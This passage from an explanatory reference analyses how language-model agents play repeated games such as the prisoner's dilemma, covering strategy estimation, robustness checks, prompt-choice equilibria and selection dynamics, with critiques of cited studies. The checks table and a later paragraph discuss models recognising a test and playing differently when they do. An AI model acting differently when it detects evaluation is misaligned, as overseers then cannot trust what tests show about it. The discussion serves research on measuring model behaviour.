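Reading a strategy from a table works if the agent follows one of the rules exactly. For agents that make errors, economists use strategy frequency estimation. The analyst draws up a menu of candidate strategies and assumes that an agent using strategy k follows it in each round with probability 1 − e and does the opposite with probability e. If the agent's moves differ from the strategy's predictions in m of n rounds, the likelihood of the match is

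L = (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵐ eᵐ.

GPT-4 played two matches against opponents that defect, 20 rounds in all. With an error rate e of 0.05, GRIM predicts every move, so its likelihood is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift each get eight moves wrong, so each has a likelihood of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

With data from many matches, the analyst also estimates how common each strategy is. The likelihood of each match is then φ₁L₁ + φ₂L₂ + …, where φₖ is the share of matches played with strategy k. The analyst chooses the shares and e to make the whole data set as likely as possible. Economists developed the method for groups of people who use different strategies. For a single model, a result of 60% GRIM and 40% always cooperate would describe a mixed strategy, in which the model picks one of the two for each match and keeps to it.

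*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) applied the method to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100 matches of 100 rounds against each opponent, and each opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Random opponents are useful because they lead an agent into many different histories. Llama 3's play was closest to GRIM whatever the opponent's cooperation rate. The other two models resembled GRIM against hostile opponents and Always Cooperate against opponents that cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

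These labels have less support than they appear to. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, a GRIM player cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the remaining 98, so only the first few rounds of each match distinguish it from always defect. The label also changes with the opponent, which is a bigger problem. A strategy specifies what to do after every history, so the same strategy should fit the model's play against all opponents. A rule such as "cooperate unless the other player defected more than three times in the last ten rounds" would look like GRIM against a hostile opponent and like always cooperate against a friendly one. The method could not identify this rule because it can only choose from a list of candidate strategies that did not include it.

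The estimated error rate gives some warning of this. If e is 0.2, even the best candidate tried gets one move in five wrong, so the analyst should look for a better one before computing any equilibrium.

### Training a classifier

The analyst can also generate matches between known strategies, add errors, and train a program to identify the strategy behind a sequence of moves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using a small neural network and four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The network identified the right strategy 98.5% of the time on artificial matches, and 93.6% of the time when they contained a kind of noise it hadn't been trained on.

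That accuracy is weak evidence about language models, whose strategies may not be among the four. Han and colleagues therefore first checked whether each sequence of ten moves matched any of the strategies exactly, and recorded where each label came from. Among the 20,000 sequences they collected from language models, 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97.1% of the win-stay lose-shift labels went to sequences that matched no strategy exactly. They describe the labels as resemblances only. The four strategies also don't include GRIM, which the earlier studies most often attributed to models.

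They also summarised responses without any menu. Two of their measures are

reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)],
persistence = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)].

Reciprocity is the effect of the other player's last move on the agent's next move, and persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0, while GRIM has a value of ½ for both. In all five models tested, persistence was larger than reciprocity.

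Pooling different agents may partly explain this. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the pooled data have a persistence of 1 and a reciprocity of 0, even though no agent is responding to anything. Han and colleagues gave some agents a cooperative persona and others a selfish one, and two of the models often played the same action throughout a match. Estimating the measures separately for each persona would reduce the problem.

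### Changing the conditions of play

An experimenter can learn more by changing the conditions and checking whether the estimated strategy changes as theory predicts. When Payne and Alloui-Cros raised the stopping probability from 10% to 25% to 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall cooperation rate went from 85% to 77% to 2%, and GPT-4o mini's went from 88% to 87% to 96%. At 75%, δ is 0.25, half of what GRIM needs to sustain mutual cooperation. Theory therefore predicts a fall in cooperation, which occurred with Gemini but not with GPT-4o mini, whose cooperation rose. Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated play hardly responds to δ.

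In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase, even though their average scores were nearly equal, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. A strategy's survival depended on its score relative to the others in each phase, and the experimenters squared these relative scores to speed up selection. They ran each tournament only once. The cooperation rates are therefore better evidence about the two models than the population counts are.

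Another design changes the opponent's strategy in the middle of a match. A memory-one agent adjusts as soon as the last round's outcome changes, so a delay of several rounds indicates that the agent uses a longer history. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports such tests alongside a tournament against 240 classic strategies, with matches of 50 rounds or a 5% stopping probability. It reports that language models did as well as the best classic strategies, and that after a switch the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4.

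These results should be treated with caution. The human group had only ten members, and the introduction says the models adapted more slowly than people, which contradicts the abstract and the table. The table also lists a model that cooperates in 81.4% of rounds and averages 4.25. At the stated payoffs, a player can earn at most 3 when cooperating and 5 when defecting, so the average can't exceed 3.37 if both figures describe the same rounds. The tournament results include a count of matches won, which is a poor measure of success in this game because always defect never loses a match and tit-for-tat never wins one.

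### Predicting the other player before acting

GPT-4's unforgiving play in the prisoner's dilemma could be defended as an equilibrium strategy, since the prompt announced the number of rounds. *Playing repeated games with large language models* found a clearer failure in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If their choices matched, the player who preferred that option earned 10 points and the other earned 7. If they didn't match, both earned nothing.

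People often settle such games by taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so it matched the program half the time and earned an average of 5 points per round. Alternating with the program would have earned it 8.5. The program's moves were fixed, so GPT-4's play was not a best reply, even judged only by its own points.

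GPT-4 failed to alternate even though it could predict the program's moves. When asked for the program's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 on, and from round 3 when the prompt described a match between two other players. When the researchers had it state a prediction before choosing its own action, it began to alternate from round 5, and the two players' choices matched in eight rounds out of ten.

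The instruction also helped when GPT-4 played people. In an experiment with 195 participants, those who faced the version that predicted first scored about 0.74 points more in the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the instruction slightly increased joint cooperation but made no detectable difference to scores.

In the formal model, the added prediction step changes the prompt and the text before the action, so it creates a new prompted policy. The prediction is also useful evidence about why an agent plays badly. If the agent predicts correctly and then chooses badly, a longer history is unlikely to help. Convergence theorems for agents that predict and then act require both steps to work.

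### Repeating the tests on models from 2026

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* comes closest to a replication. It follows the structure of Akata and colleagues' prompts, including the announced length of the game. It tests 25 models, some released in 2026, and labels the two actions with randomly chosen letters. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated after each move by the other player.

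| Model | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The paper describes Claude's play as close to tit-for-tat and Gemini's as consistent with GRIM, mainly because Gemini forgives less often. But both strategies defect whenever the other player has just defected, so the last column can't distinguish them. They differ after DC, when the agent has defected and the other player has cooperated, but the first column combines those rounds with rounds of mutual cooperation. Supporting either label would require all four conditional rates.

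Results for Llama 3.3 show how much an inferred strategy can depend on the method. When Pal and colleagues asked the model about a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated 50 times out of 50. Here it cooperated in only 14.3% of rounds after the other player had done so. The two experiments differ in the length of the history, the announced ending and the action labels, and the newer rates also pool several cooperation games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Both results may accurately describe the model under different prompts.

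Models that look similar in earlier rounds can differ in the last one. In round 10, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated in more than 54% of cases through round 9, never did. An agent that stops cooperating only in the last round is using the round number, so it can't be described by a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round's moves.

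Estimates also go out of date when a provider updates its models, so an analyst has to repeat them each time. Overall cooperation was 50.3% for GPT-4o mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Checks that a claimed strategy should pass

Before using an estimated strategy to predict play elsewhere, an analyst should check that it holds up under changes to the prompt that leave the game the same. The table lists six checks and what failing each one implies.

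| Check | Result if the strategy is stable | What a failure implies for the formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel or reorder the actions | Same cooperation probability after each history | The strategy is defined only for one wording, or as an average over wordings |
| Multiply all payoffs by one number | Same probabilities | The agent isn't simply maximising the stated points, and the scale must be part of the prompt's description |
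| Translate the prompt | Same probabilities | Each language version is a separate policy |
| Ask about the rules and the record | Correct answers | The agent may be responding to a different game from the one in the payoff table |
| Replace the textbook game with an unfamiliar one | Choices that fit the new payoffs | The agent may be repeating a learned answer, so the estimate doesn't carry over to new games |
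| Look for signs that the model recognises a test | Same play whether or not it does | The agent has a hidden condition, and the data describe only its play in tests |

GPT-4's refusal to forgive mostly persisted when the game was relabelled. *Playing repeated games with large language models* varied the letters that labelled the actions, their order, and whether the payoffs were points, dollars or coins. Joint cooperation with the player who defected once stayed at or below 10%, except in two versions that used coins. GPT-4 failed to alternate in the battle of the sexes in every version.

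Prompt wording remains a concern with newer models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) runs GPT-5.2 and three other models on versions of the prisoner's dilemma that vary in persona format, instruction framing and how the prompt presents past rounds. It then tests each pair of versions for differences in payoffs and cooperation. Testing every pair is sensible because an average over versions can hide opposite effects.

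**Rescaled stakes.** Multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies the value of every strategy by 10, so best replies and equilibria stay the same. (For ε-equilibria, this holds only if ε also grows tenfold.) Han and colleagues tested language models at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs. Copies of the same model played each other for ten announced rounds, in five languages and with different personas, making 200,000 decisions in total.

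| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

All five models failed, and a permutation test ruled out chance. The effects differ in direction between models, so averaging hides much of the change. The average varies by only 15.4 percentage points, less than the range for three of the five models.

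Grok mostly defected at tiny stakes and mostly cooperated at large ones, which a fixed preference for cooperating can't explain. Suppose that, with the payoffs used in this reference, an agent gets a fixed bonus b for cooperating while all the points are multiplied by λ. In a single round, cooperating is then the better choice against a cooperator if b is greater than 2λ, and against a defector if b is greater than λ. Cooperation should therefore fall as the stakes rise. Han and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the way models process fractions, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

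Rescaling the payoffs can reverse the effect of an instruction. At the two smallest scales, Gemini cooperated 46 percentage points less with the persona "You are cooperative" than with "You are selfish". At the larger scales, it cooperated 22 points more with the cooperative persona. Qwen and Grok cooperated more with the selfish persona at both small and large scales. A persona tested with payoffs of 3 and 5 may therefore not work the same way with payoffs of 0.03 and 0.05.

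Rescaling payoffs is different from changing the incentives. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, a software framework for running such games, compared "harsh", conventional and "mild" versions of the prisoner's dilemma on four models available in early 2025. The models defected more in the harsh version and less in the mild one, and FAIRGAME gives a model a worse score the larger the difference between those two versions. But the lowest δ at which GRIM sustains cooperation is 0.625 in the harsh version, 0.33 in the conventional one and 0.25 in the mild one, so a good player may have reason to play the versions differently, whereas responding to pure rescaling is clearly a fault.

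Buscemi and colleagues ran their games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese, collecting 72,000 decisions in total. Mistral Large varied most between languages, and Llama 3.1 405B was among the steadier models. Han and colleagues, using templates from the same framework, found that language also affects how strongly a model responds to the stakes. Within each model, the range of cooperation rates across the ten scales of stakes was about twice as large in some languages as in others.

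Part of this may be a translation error. The Chinese and Arabic templates describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward, so their task differs from the English one. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five language versions as five different prompts and draw no conclusions about culture. To compare languages fairly, someone would need to confirm that the translations describe the same game.

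A model that misreads the payoff table can play a consistent strategy for the wrong game. Fontana and colleagues asked their models for the payoffs, past moves and running totals during play. Accuracy was between 80% and 100% on most questions. Llama 2 had trouble adding up its points until the researchers put the totals in the prompt.

A model that answers questions correctly may still not play sensibly. With the full history in its prompt, Llama 2 learned within about ten rounds to defect against an opponent that always defected. It then gradually returned to cooperation, and after round 50 it always cooperated. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. A ten-round match would have missed the return to cooperation, so the length of a match limits what can be concluded about a model's strategy.

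**Unfamiliar games.** Language models are trained on many texts about the prisoner's dilemma, and some experiments make the game very easy to recognise. Singh and colleagues named it in their prompt and called the actions "cooperate" and "defect". Buscemi and colleagues tried to disguise the game as a story about plane crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with consequences such as starvation instead of numbers. Cooperation stayed high, but when asked, the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. The result therefore couldn't show whether the models favour cooperation or were repeating what they had learned about the game.

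A better test changes the right answer while keeping the game's familiar appearance. In the payoff table used here, raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and the exploited player's payoff from 0 to 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. If an agent told to maximise its points still defects, it is probably matching a remembered example instead of working through the payoffs.

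**Signs of a test.** Recognising the game is different from recognising an experiment, although one may lead to the other. An analyst can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or compare its play under prompts that look like an experiment with its play under prompts that look like ordinary work. Asking the model afterwards gives weaker evidence, because it shows that the model can recognise the situation when asked, not that this influenced its moves. If play differs between the two kinds of prompt, the analyst needs to estimate a separate strategy for each, and more matches with experiment-like prompts will improve only one of the estimates.

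## Analysing the choice of prompt as a game

A user who deploys an agent sets its cooperation probabilities indirectly, by writing a prompt. The model turns the prompt into a strategy, and the user receives the payoff that this strategy earns against the one produced by another user's prompt. If the other user chooses a prompt just as carefully, the two users are playing a game in which the actions are prompts.

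In this prompt game, the players are the users, and each chooses a prompt from a set only once, before the first round. If one user picks x and the other picks y, the first earns U(x, y), the discounted payoff of the strategy that x produces against the strategy that y produces. Each entry in the payoff table therefore represents a whole repeated game.

### Equilibrium between prompts

Quanyan Zhu gave a definition of equilibrium for such games in July 2025, in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*. The models are fixed and the players choose only prompts. A pair of prompts (x*, y*) is an equilibrium if

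- U₁(x*, y*) ≥ U₁(x, y*) for every prompt x on the first player's menu, and
- U₂(x*, y*) ≥ U₂(x*, y) for every prompt y on the second player's menu.

There may be no pair of prompts from which neither user would gain by switching, for instance if one user gains when the two prompts match and the other gains when they differ. Zhu proves that at least one equilibrium exists if both menus of prompts are finite and the users may choose at random. The proof uses nothing specific to language models, because once every pair of prompts has an expected payoff, the users are playing an ordinary finite game and Nash's 1950 theorem applies.

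Zhu also compares a player who is limited to prompts with one who can use any strategy. Against a fixed opponent, the limited player's best strategy never earns more than the unrestricted player's best strategy, because the unrestricted player can also use every strategy that a prompt can produce.

Zhu's example is rock-paper-scissors. One player can choose a prompt that makes the model play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or one that gives each move probability 1/3. The other player's prompts give either 1/3 each or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The paper reports small positive payoffs for the first player in two of the four pairings, but the stated probabilities give a payoff of 0 in all four. Every pair of prompts is therefore an equilibrium, including those in which the first player chooses paper 60% of the time. An unrestricted opponent would respond to that strategy by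 always playing scissors and earn 0.4 per round, but neither of the opponent's prompts makes the model do this.

The comparison holds only while the opponent stays fixed. Zhu notes that in a game, a larger menu can leave a player worse off. Suppose the first user can choose only a prompt that yields GRIM, while the second can choose any prompt. At δ = 0.9, the second user's best reply is to cooperate, and both earn 3. Adding a prompt that yields always defect to the first user's menu creates a new equilibrium in which both users choose defection and earn 1.

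Zhu's players act once and simultaneously. The extension to repeated play replaces the action probabilities with a full strategy, and the one-round payoff with the discounted payoff. Both results still hold, since the table is still finite and the unrestricted player still has more to choose from. But a user who deviates by switching prompts now changes the agent's response to every history at once. The user can make the agent defect in round seven and otherwise play as before only if some prompt on the menu does that.

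A prompt also works as a commitment. Two tit-for-tat strategies do not form a subgame perfect equilibrium, because a player would rather not retaliate. This is not a problem when users choose their prompts before the first round and have no later decision to make, but it becomes one if they can rewrite their prompts between rounds. Zhu's framework allows such rewriting, because a player's choice of prompt can depend on information about past interactions.

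### Three prompts at δ = 0.9

Suppose both users choose from the same three prompts, which make their agents play always defect, GRIM and Forgiver respectively. This is realistic because Pal and colleagues found instructions that made GPT-4o play close to each of these strategies. The table gives the row user's payoff.

| | Always defect | GRIM | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1.4 | 3.105 |
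| **GRIM** | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Forgiver** | 0.474 | 3 | 3 |

The highest entry in each column shows the best reply to that prompt. Always defect is the best reply to itself and to Forgiver, while GRIM and Forgiver tie as best replies to GRIM. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which both users choose always defect or both choose GRIM. If one user chooses GRIM and the other Forgiver, their agents cooperate in every round, but this is not an equilibrium because the GRIM user could switch to always defect and earn 3.105.

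The cooperative equilibrium has three times the payoff of the other, and a user needs little confidence that the opponent will cooperate to aim for it. Compared with always defect, GRIM scores 0.1 less against a defector and 1.6 more against another GRIM player. If those are the only two possible opponents, GRIM is the better choice once the chance of meeting another GRIM player exceeds 1/17, or about 5.9%.

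Users can also randomise. Suppose each chooses GRIM with probability g and Forgiver otherwise. Both prompts then earn 3, while a user who switches to always defect earns 1.4g + 3.105(1 − g). Defection doesn't pay if

g ≥ (3.105 − 3)/(3.105 − 1.4) ≈ 0.062.

Any mix with more than about 6.2% GRIM therefore resists defectors. Only the GRIM users deter defection, but the Forgiver users benefit too, and as long as nobody defects, this doesn't lower the GRIM users' payoffs. Adding cleverer prompts to the menu doesn't raise the threshold, because an agent can't tell GRIM from Forgiver without defecting, and its first defection ends cooperation with GRIM for good.

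Errors change this. If every action has a 1% chance of flipping, two GRIM agents earn 2.69 each and two Forgivers earn 2.92 each. When GRIM meets Forgiver, GRIM earns 2.99 and Forgiver earns 2.63. The choice between these two prompts is then itself a prisoner's dilemma, because GRIM earns more than Forgiver against every prompt on the menu, but two users who both choose Forgiver earn more than two who both choose GRIM.

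### Filling in the table by simulation

The numbers above come from the formula for memory-one strategies. For agents that read long transcripts, an analyst has to estimate each entry by running matches between two prompts, weighting the payoffs by δ and averaging. A symmetric game with k prompts has k(k + 1)/2 pairings, which is 6 for three prompts and 5,050 for a hundred.

Estimating the payoffs accurately takes long matches and many of them. At δ = 0.9, the rounds after the fifteenth carry 21% of the total weight, and a match has to run for 44 rounds to bring the missing weight below 1%. In the worked example, two Forgivers fail to be in equilibrium because of the difference between payoffs of 3.105 and 3. If payoffs vary between matches with a standard deviation of 0.5, the analyst needs about 175 matches per pairing before that difference exceeds the 95% margin of error. With fewer matches,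 the estimated payoffs could easily make two Forgivers wrongly appear to be in equilibrium.

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, built games of this kind from conversations in which two models schedule a meeting, trade fruit or debate a topic. In the fruit trades and debates, an action is an instruction about how to write the next message, such as to use a calm tone. Another model reads the finished conversation and works out each side's payoff. An earlier version of the paper gives two reasons for using a finite set of actions instead of treating the model's internal weights as the strategy: an equilibrium may not exist when choices are continuous, and nobody could interpret the result.

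The main solver, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly shifts each player towards the instructions that would have earned more at each point in the conversation. In debates scored from 0 to 1, a player with no special instruction would gain 0.106 on average by switching to the solver's choices. Once both players follow the solver, the gain from deviating is 0.024. The gains in the other two domains are smaller but show the same pattern. These figures cover only deviations to instructions on the menu, so an unlisted instruction might yield a larger gain.

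A prompt's label can also be a poor guide to what the model does. When Gemp and colleagues asked a model to identify the style of 100 debate messages, it recognised the instructed style in 75% of them. The rate was 98% for appeals to logic but 56% for appeals to character. The payoff table is still valid, because each entry records the prompt's payoff, but it doesn't show that the named style produced that payoff.

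### Prompts that spread by imitation

Users may not solve a payoff table at all and may simply copy whoever is doing well. Replicator dynamics describes this process. Let xᵢ be the share of users with prompt i and uᵢ what that prompt earns on average against the current population. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, the next share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ exp(ηuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(ηuⱼ),

where η sets the speed of change. Prompts that earn more than average spread and the others shrink. The same calculation serves as a solver, and Gemp and colleagues use a form of it that way. When the players' interests are not directly opposed, however, the guarantee is weaker than Nash equilibrium. The average of play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over prompts from which no player gains by committing in advance to a single prompt.

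If the worked example starts with a third of users on each prompt, always defect dies out, leaving about 57% GRIM and 43% Forgiver. Other starting points lead to universal defection. For small η, defectors take over if

a + 0.2f > 16g,

where a, g and f are the starting shares of always defect, GRIM and Forgiver, and they die out if the inequality is reversed.

Defectors can still die out when GRIM starts below the 6.2% threshold. In a population with 3% GRIM, 97% Forgiver and a trace of defectors, the defectors at first grow to about 12%. But they lower Forgiver's payoff more than GRIM's, so GRIM's share rises relative to Forgiver's until defection is no longer advantageous. The defectors then disappear, and GRIM ends up at about 18%. Defectors take over only if GRIM starts below about 1.2%.

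*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) applied selection to prompts for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Models turned each attitude into programs, which then competed in a Moran process. In this form of selection for finite populations, agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* reports that in this study, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative strategies dominated in balanced populations and under most prompting conditions.

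Outcomes are much worse in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each choose one of three models and either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. Each user's agent receives a program at random from the 512 available for that combination. Users can see another user's earnings, model and attitude, but not the program. They are more likely to copy users who earn more, and they occasionally switch at random.

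The agents play three games for 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and shared equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that can run out. The table shows the share of users with the Collective attitude at the end, and welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff (0%) to the highest (100%).

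| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

One explanation is that in a small group, several Collective users sometimes meet by chance and do very well together, which encourages others to copy them. This rarely happens in a group of 64. Agents also see only how many players cooperated, so they can't punish a particular defector as GRIM does.

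But group size also changes the stage game. In the public goods game, a player in a group of n gets back 2/n of each unit they contribute, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Free-riding is therefore far more tempting in the larger group, whatever the prompts are. An experiment that held this return constant would better measure the effect of group size alone.

The same attitude also produces different strategies depending on the model. In the public goods game, Collective programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 68% of the situations tested, compared with 39% for those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A user who copied a successful neighbour's attitude but used a different model could therefore get quite a different strategy.

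### Choosing among six models

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, analyses a similar choice, but between models instead of prompts. Users pick Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, or Gemini 3 Flash with or without reasoning. All agents have the same instruction to maximise their total points. In the repeated games, agents are told that there is an 80% chance of another round (δ = 0.8) and see the last three rounds. Every combination of models plays each of four games three times.

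To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. Across all pairings, the average payoff is 0.587 when the games are repeated and 0.072 when they are played once. After 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares, the average with repetition rises to 0.992. Without repetition it falls to 0.021, as selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperates fairly often.

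The averages hide large differences between games. Rescaling the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report for each game gives these figures:

| Repeated game | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Trust game (invest and share the returns) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Traveller's dilemma (two sellers undercut each other) | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Public goods game with three players | 0.33 | 0.99 |

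The models behave no differently in the last column, because selection changes only how many users choose each one. In the public goods game, Claude and the two versions of Gemini earn at least 1.49 against the final population, where full cooperation would earn 1.5, while the other three models earn 1.31 or less. The figure of 0.992 therefore shows that some of the available models cooperate well with one another and that users who copy success would find them, but it doesn't show that any given pair of models will cooperate.

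Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* concludes that these mechanisms can make selection reward cooperation. This outcome is not guaranteed, because universal defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. The simulations also start from equal shares, and the three-prompt example shows that a population that starts with enough defectors can move towards defection instead. The contrast with the results of Willis and colleagues is also smaller than it first appears, because CoopEval's games have two or three players, while the worst collapses in the other study occurred in groups of 64.

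Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly depended on δ. CoopEval's payoffs are 1 for mutual defection, 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for exploiting a cooperator, and the average payoff was 1.86 at δ = 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. Varying the window between two and four rounds made similarly little difference. These results don't show that the models ignore the chance of another round. With these payoffs, GRIM sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/2, so players who understood the game perfectly could also behave the same way at all three values. A test below that threshold, such as at δ = 0.3, would be much more informative.

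### How the menu decides the answer

Which pairs of prompts are equilibria depends on which prompts the players can choose from. In the three-prompt example, removing GRIM leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium, while removing always defect makes every pair of prompts an equilibrium in which each player earns 3.

A new prompt can overturn a cooperative equilibrium without being hostile. Suppose users can initially choose only between the unreliable tit-for-tat agent from the earlier sections and always defect. Two users who both choose the agent are in equilibrium, since each earns 2.44 and would earn 1.79 by switching to always defect. Users then get a third option, a prompt that yields always cooperate.

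| | Always defect | Unreliable tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1.79 | 5 |
| **Unreliable tit-for-tat** | 0.80 | 2.44 | 3.16 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 2.76 | 3 |

The best reply to the agent is "always cooperate", so a user would now switch to it. But the best reply to "always cooperate" is "always defect". Mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium left, even though the new prompt is the friendliest one possible.

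Adding near-duplicate prompts to the menu can change how the prompts rank. If an analyst ranks the original three prompts by their average payoff across the menu, GRIM comes first. If the menu contains fifteen rewordings of the Forgiver prompt instead of one, always defect comes first, although neither pure equilibrium has changed. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also report deviation ratings, a ranking that adding copies of an existing agent does not change.

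An analyst can test a menu of prompts by adding to it. In Gemp and colleagues' method, Prompt-Space Response-Oracles, the analyst first solves the game for the current menu. A language model then proposes new prompts, and the analyst tests them against the current equilibrium and adds the best one to the menu. The process repeats until the best candidate is already on the menu. In the fruit-trading game, the first menu was "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and the equilibrium put the most weight on "submissive". The search then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", and the most weight shifted from "submissive" to more forceful tones. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) likewise gives the players of rock-paper-scissors more prompts and arrives at a different equilibrium, although it assumes which prompts earn the most instead of measuring it.

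Searching for better prompts can show that an equilibrium is fragile but can't prove that it is safe, because there is always another prompt to try. Zhu's comparison with an unrestricted player is more useful here because the best reply among all strategies limits what any new prompt could earn against a fixed opponent. Against GRIM at δ = 0.9, that limit is 3, so no new prompt can overturn the equilibrium in which both users choose GRIM. Against the unreliable agent, the limit is 2.76, which the always-cooperate prompt already earns.

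Nobody can compute this limit for an agent that reads a long transcript, so the analyst must rely on whatever gains a search finds. The limit also assumes that one user can switch prompts while the other agent stays the same. That assumption fails if a provider changes the model behind both agents, so *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats the provider as the player.

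## Analysing agents that run on the same model

A Nash test changes one player's strategy and holds the other's fixed. If both agents use a strategy σ, the test compares U(σ, σ) with U(σ′, σ) for every alternative σ′. This makes sense when two people choose separately, but when both agents run on one model, it may be impossible to change only one agent's strategy. A provider that retrains the model to play σ′ changes both agents at once, so it has to compare U(σ, σ) with U(σ′, σ′).

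Two Forgivers narrowly fail the Nash test at δ = 0.9, because one agent gains by switching alone to permanent defection. If a provider makes the switch for both agents, however, each earns 1 instead of 3. When all players change together, the best strategy is the one that earns most against itself, so always cooperate passes the test for joint changes at every δ. With rare errors, win-stay lose-shift earns far more against itself than GRIM does, because it recovers from them.

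A user who edits one agent's prompt changes only that agent, even if both agents run on the same model. The right comparison therefore depends on who makes the change.

Sharing a model doesn't by itself correlate the agents' moves. Suppose both agents follow a policy that is known to cooperate with probability 0.7, and the program samples their replies independently. They both cooperate in 49% of rounds, just as two unrelated agents with that policy would. One agent's move is evidence about the other's only if the observer is unsure what the policy is. Someone who thinks the model either always cooperates in a given situation or never does can infer one copy's move from the other's.

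Models can also act alike for reasons other than shared weights. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in coordination games. The models made very similar choices even without an incentive to match, and both models and people made their choices more or less similar when the payoffs rewarded doing so. The models were extremely good at choosing the same action but worse than people at keeping their choices different when that was rewarded.

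### Treating the provider as the player

*Who Is Really Playing?* models a large population of clients who play many copies of one game at the same time. The game has roles, such as row and column player. Each client follows one provider's instructions. Everyone knows each provider's share of the clients in each role, but nobody knows which provider advises the opponent in a particular match. A provider can therefore give different instructions to its row and column clients, but it can't make them depend on whether the opponent is also its client. The provider's payoff is the total that its clients earn.

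Online advertising already has a similar structure. Advertisers set budgets and goals, and a platform bids on their behalf, sometimes for several advertisers competing for the same ad space.

If every provider advises only one role, a one-shot game has the same equilibrium outcomes as it would without providers. A provider that advises only row players can't affect what column players do, and its clients never meet one another. It earns the most by having each client play a best reply to the column population, which is the ordinary Nash condition. New equilibria can appear only when some provider advises more than one role, because its instructions then also affect how its clients' opponents play.

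The paper's prisoner's dilemma pays each player −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. (Adding 5 to every payoff gives the game used elsewhere in this reference.) One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and the other advises 10%. If the smaller provider tells everyone to defect, the larger one has these options:

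| Larger provider's instruction | Average in matches between its own clients | Average against the other provider's clients | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | −2 | −5 | −2.3 |
| Cooperate in one role, defect in the other | −2.5 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
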